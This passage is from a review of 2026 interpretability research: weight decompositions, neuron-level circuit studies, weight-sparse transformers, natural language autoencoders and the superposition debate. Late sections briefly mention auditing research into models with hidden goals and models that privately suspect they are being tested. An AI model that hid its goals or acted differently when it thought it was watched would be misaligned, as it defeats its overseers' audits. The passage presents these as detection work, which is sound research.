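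ASPD scales to larger models by giving up much of the original idea. It doesn't require its parts to sum to the weights, or the output to be preserved when unused parts are removed, because Cao and colleagues found that losses for these properties had mixed or negative effects. But those requirements stopped parts from multiplying as the dictionary grows. Cao and colleagues treat transcoders as a special case of their framework, and ASPD has more in common with transcoders than with VPD.

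### What the weights explain

The clearest gain over activation dictionaries concerns attention patterns, which attribution graphs take as given. A head's attention pattern depends on a score for each pair of tokens, the dot product of a query from the current token and a key from an earlier one. VPD splits the matrices that produce queries and keys, which turns the score into a sum over pairs of subcomponents. Apart from an adjustment for the distance between the tokens, it is

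score = Σ (v_c·x)(u_c·u_d)(v_d·y),

where x and y are the inputs at the current and the earlier token, c runs over the query subcomponents and d over the key subcomponents.

Most subcomponents spread over several heads. In one layer of the 67-million-parameter model, a single pair of query and key subcomponents produces attention to recent tokens in several heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply, while removing other query subcomponents had little effect. Another query subcomponent, for forms of "to be", interacts with a key subcomponent for "it", which lets the model detect phrases such as "it is". Other researchers have extended CLT graphs to attention but have not found units that span several heads.

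Cao and colleagues partially checked ASPD against a circuit that researchers already knew. To complete a sentence in which John gives something to Mary, GPT-2 small can suppress the name that has already appeared twice. They decomposed all 72 of the model's matrices and found parts that detect the repeated name and pass this information to later heads. Removing one pair of query and key parts from the weights largely suppressed the expected attention pattern.

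The gain is smaller for MLP layers. VPD's attribution graphs show how strongly one subcomponent influences another, but not what function of its inputs the network computes. Several subcomponents can feed the same neuron, and the team has only preliminary results on how they interact there. Explaining the geometry of SAE latents was one of the original reasons for the program, but nobody has yet used a decomposition to do it.

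Circuits that a model uses all the time are also hard to separate, because random masking separates two mechanisms only if the model sometimes needs one without the other. A participant in the discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* expected the method to struggle if a layer contains many circuits that are active on every token. The pair for recent tokens is active on more than 96% of tokens.

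Editing the weights tests a decomposition without relying on known answers. Bushnaq's team changed what one subcomponent writes so that the model would complete emoticons with the letter "o". The edit worked, but LoRA fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects. With only 10 examples, LoRA disrupted the model less near the emoticons but more elsewhere. The team admits that it picked a favorable case. In *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, fine-tuning just the one subcomponent whose description mentioned only German improved results. Decompositions may therefore be most useful for edits where labeled examples are scarce.

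*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) objects more generally that a learned decomposition, including a dictionary, may reflect its own training objective instead of the model's computation. VPD's low agreement between seeds gives this objection some support. Its consistent results across different tests are evidence against the objection, but they come from one small model. The paper proposes instead to train a model with most of its weights fixed at zero, so that researchers can interpret the remaining weights without decomposing them.

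## Interpreting models without a learned dictionary

Researchers must train SAEs, transcoders and weight decompositions before using them to study a model. The model's own MLP neurons need no extra training, and in 2026 several groups returned to studying them.

In most recent language models, an MLP neuron multiplies two numbers. For an input x, its activation is

h = SiLU(g) × u, with g = w_gate·x and u = w_up·x.

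SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, equal to g × σ(g), where σ rises from 0 to 1. The neuron adds h times a fixed direction to the residual stream. Because u can be negative, the neuron can push either along that direction or opposite to it, and some studies treat its positive and negative sides as separate units called poles.

### Circuits made of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how many neurons it takes to explain a behavior. It tests Llama-3.1-8B on the verb-agreement task from *Sparse Feature Circuits* and compares neurons with latents from Llama Scope.

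Earlier comparisons had used the entries of an MLP layer's output as neurons. This put neurons at a disadvantage, because one active neuron usually changes almost every entry of the output and so is counted as thousands of small effects. The output's coordinates are as arbitrary as the residual stream's, whereas the model applies its nonlinear function to each neuron's activation separately. Switching from outputs to activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

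The team also changed how it estimates a neuron's effect. If m is the model's preference for the correct verb form over the wrong one, the estimate is

(h − h′) × ∂m/∂h,

where h′ is the neuron's activation on a matching prompt that calls for the other verb form. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the slope over several points between h′ and h, which is slow and can be noisy in deep models. Arora's team used RelP, which needs only one backward pass. RelP computes the slope in a simplified copy of the model, which keeps attention patterns, rescaling factors and σ(g) fixed, much as an attribution graph does.

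The simplified neuron is still a product of g and u, so plain gradient attribution counts its input twice. Suppose σ(g) is about 1, g is 3 and u is 2. The activation is 6, but gradient attribution assigns 6 each to the paths through g and u, for a total of 12. RelP halves both, so they add up to 6.

With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits, but RelP closed the gap. Keeping about 200 neurons and setting the others to their averages preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, while removing those 200 eliminated nearly all of it. Neurons were also competitive with Gemma Scope latents on Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

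The team then repeated Anthropic's Dallas experiment on the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. RelP selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups like Anthropic's. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 similar questions, changing the strength of one neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state.

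This is good evidence that sparse circuits don't require a dictionary, but it doesn't show that each neuron in them has a clear meaning. The researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand, and one of the two in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston. The connections are also hard to interpret because there are so many. In the verb task, it took about 100,000 of them to preserve just over 80% of the behavior.

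### What counts as one job

In October 2026, Cammarata at Goodfire estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, based on preliminary audits, that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

A neuron with a single function can respond to inputs that don't look alike. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then expanded during training to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and thinks it explains most of the remaining neurons that seem to mix unrelated things.

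In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) defined a neuron's jobs by tracing which earlier neurons drive its activation and which later ones use its output, then grouping similar cases into "modes". Most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron had a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes.

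At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, interpreted neurons' output directions with the Jacobian lens, which uses the average effect of a change in an activation to translate directions into concepts. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the concept "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. The neuron's inputs look unrelated, and an automated description based on them doesn't mention John.

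| Study | Unit | What makes it one job | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | One pole of a neuron | Its strong activations have a common theme, including offshoots | Roughly 90% have one main job |
| Tigges and colleagues | A neuron | Similar circuits drive it and use its output | Most have one mode or one dominant mode |
| Shone and Dunlap | A neuron's output in one case | It does not add two unrelated concepts at once | Two unrelated concepts in about 1% of cases or fewer |

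The three results support one another only loosely. A neuron can pass Shone and Dunlap's test even if it fires on many unrelated inputs, so their 1% figure doesn't estimate how many neurons are polysemantic in the usual sense. The figure also depends on the lens, and Anthropic reports that noise from some token positions corrupts the averages behind it.

Goodfire tested its descriptions more directly. Using only a neuron's description, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. But the comparison was with random text, so a vague description such as "places in the western United States" might do well for the Colorado neuron. In a harder test, the language model predicted the neuron's activation on each token. Replacing the real activations with these predictions undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, measured against the most that could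 be undone.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges*, however, reports that even the neurons most strongly tied to a concept consistently respond to others as well, though different concepts tend to produce different ranges of activation. Both findings could be right if a neuron's strongest activations belong to one concept and its weaker ones to others. The remaining question would then be whether the weaker activations matter.

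### Whether weak activations matter

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on the cutoff chosen. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic, but also weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

Tigges and colleagues defend their focus on strong activations with an experiment on a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each token raised the next-token loss by only 2.9%. If the loss started at 2, the probability of the correct token would typically fall by about 6%.

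inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In all four families of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The rise was only 1.4-fold in the Granite family, whose models span a much narrower range of sizes.

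The largest Gemma 3 model, which has 62 layers, needs about 4,600 neurons per layer on each token. Gemma Scope 2's SAEs for that model use 10 or 100 latents per site, although they leave part of the activation unexplained. A circuit for one behavior can therefore involve few neurons even when a full account of what the model does on a token requires many.

Goodfire's headline figure of 7.8% also leaves out some of the model's active neurons. Each layer has a shared expert that processes every token, in addition to the experts that the router selects, and Tigges's team left the shared expert untouched. With the shared experts' neurons included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. But when inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, 12% were enough, so this model is still fairly sparse.

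Another objection is that an average over ordinary text can stay almost unchanged even if a weak activation is decisive on one prompt in a million. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that part of the field's original aim was to anticipate harmful behavior in unfamiliar situations, so it matters which prompts researchers test.

In practical tests, neurons have had results similar to those of SAE latents, but better on steering. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons using their descriptions, the passages that activate them most and the concepts they write. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find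 hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models.

### Models trained with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the model itself easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of entries they kept until, in the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept over many coordinates.

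The team tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, a pruning algorithm searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still perform it, with all other nodes fixed at their average activations. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall loss.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections, few enough to describe completely:

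1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron fires on any opening quotation mark. A second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the current token, where it determines which mark the model writes.

A circuit for closing nested lists is stronger evidence because Gao and colleagues used it to predict a mistake. The model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all previous tokens. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give 0.02. They therefore expected the model to fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

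*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* extends the evidence beyond selected tasks. Because a weight can play different roles in different circuits, the study looks for explanations of individual weights that hold over the whole training distribution. It finds them for a substantial share of the nonzero weights, a far larger share than in dense models.

Small circuits can still be misleading. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, from Anthropic's fellowship program, replicated the main results but found evidence that the pruned circuits do not reflect the model's computations. The pruning algorithm optimizes for low task loss, so it could find a set of nodes that solves the task in a way the full model does not. Gao's team had shown that removing a circuit's nodes severely harms performance, which establishes that the model needs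 those nodes but not that it uses them as the circuit suggests.

The larger obstacle is making sparse models capable. At a fixed model size, removing more weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Increasing the total number of weights improves this tradeoff, but Gao and colleagues had trouble scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. Sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run, and the team considers them unlikely ever to match the best models.

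To explain existing models, the team trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. Training requires the dense model's predictions to be preserved when part of the computation runs through the sparse one. Each bridge is in effect an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations, so the method uses a learned dictionary again. The results are preliminary.

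### Written descriptions in place of latents

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) keeps the SAE's goal of reconstructing an activation but replaces the list of latents with text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic built it from two copies of the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives an activation vector x in place of one token's embedding and writes a description z.
2. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one under study, reads z and outputs a vector R(z).
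3. Training minimizes ‖x − R(z)‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with smaller errors earning higher rewards.

The verbalizer wrote nonsense at first, so before the main training the team trained both parts on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. This gave an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised it to 0.6 to 0.8.

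Unlike an SAE, an NLA can describe how concepts relate, and its users don't have to infer what a latent means from examples. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives this as a reason for the method, noting that the outputs of SAEs and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves". But an SAE needs only a few matrix multiplications per activation, whereas an NLA's verbalizer must generate a passage with a full-sized language model.

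Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a description is true. An NLA's two parts could develop a private code in which, say, "rabbit" stands for a direction unrelated to rabbits, which would mislead a reader even if the reconstruction were perfect. A penalty for drifting too far from ordinary language makes such codes less likely, but the reconstruction loss doesn't rule them out. The summaries explained about a third of the variance even though they describe the text rather than the model's processing of it. An NLA might therefore get much of its score by describing the input, a problem it shares with SAEs.

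False details are common enough that the researchers read descriptions for recurring themes. For example, an NLA describing a text about a historical dynasty might name a king the text never mentions. Claims that recur over several neighboring tokens are more often true.

Interventions provide some evidence that the descriptions capture information the model uses. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a rhyming couplet, the NLA's description at the end of the first line suggested that the model was planning to end the second with "rabbit". The team replaced the description's rabbit-related words with mouse-related ones, ran both descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens* post reports that a smaller replication, on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion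 parameters, produced workable descriptions of simple concepts but had no success with planned rhymes.

NLAs have been most useful in audits. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and NLA descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. This led the team to faulty training examples that paired English translations of prompts with replies still in the original language. In a version of the hidden-goal exercise by Marks and others, AI agents with NLAs found the source of the misalignment more often than agents with other tools. They could succeed without the training data, which semantic search had relied on in the original exercise.

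The team also used NLAs to detect when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Nobody can check this directly, but as expected, the measurements were higher on test transcripts than on real conversations and fell when the researchers made the tests more realistic.

### The challenge to superposition

If most neurons serve one function, the original motivation for SAEs may have been mistaken. Cammarata argues that it was, starting with the examples that first persuaded the field. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in Inception v1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They interpreted this as superposition, in which later neurons could recover the car feature from the combination of dog neurons, but Cammarata now says that none of them do.

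A retraining experiment strengthens the argument. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original Inception v1 were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in a retrained version with an improved architecture and the same size and training data. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones used broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated concepts as the toy models of superposition would suggest.

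*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons describe AlexNet, an image model from 2012, less well than principal components do. This result is consistent with Cammarata's account, which blames early architectures for unclear neurons, so it does not settle the matter. The circuits in OpenAI's sparse models were 16 times smaller than those in dense models, but this does not show that dense networks are tangled, because a dense neuron reads from every coordinate of the residual stream and so has many connections even if it has only one function.

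Part of the superposition hypothesis would also still hold if every neuron were monosemantic. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from the polysemantic neurons it was meant to explain. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons (32 layers of 14,336), which all write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. Even if each neuron represented exactly one feature, their output directions could not all be orthogonal. The residual stream, where most SAEs are trained, would still hold more features than dimensions.

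The neuron studies therefore weaken the case for SAEs on MLP activations, where Bricken's team began, more than the case for SAEs on the residual stream. They also suggest another way to interpret the stream, because the neurons' output directions already form a dictionary with 112 entries per dimension. Each neuron's activation gives the exact strength of its entry, and the scaled entries add up to everything the MLP layers write, with no reconstruction error. Shone and Dunlap's finding that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers makes such a dictionary more practical. However, it leaves out what attention layers write and would be far less sparse than an SAE.

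Better tools explain at least some of why neurons seem more interpretable now than in 2023, when the median neuron in Bricken's one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. For example, the neuron for "John" is hard to understand from its inputs but easy from its output. Models have changed too, and Arora's team suggests that gated MLPs and mixtures of experts may have made neurons sparser. Applying the 2026 methods to Bricken's model would help separate the effect of better tools from that of changes in the models.
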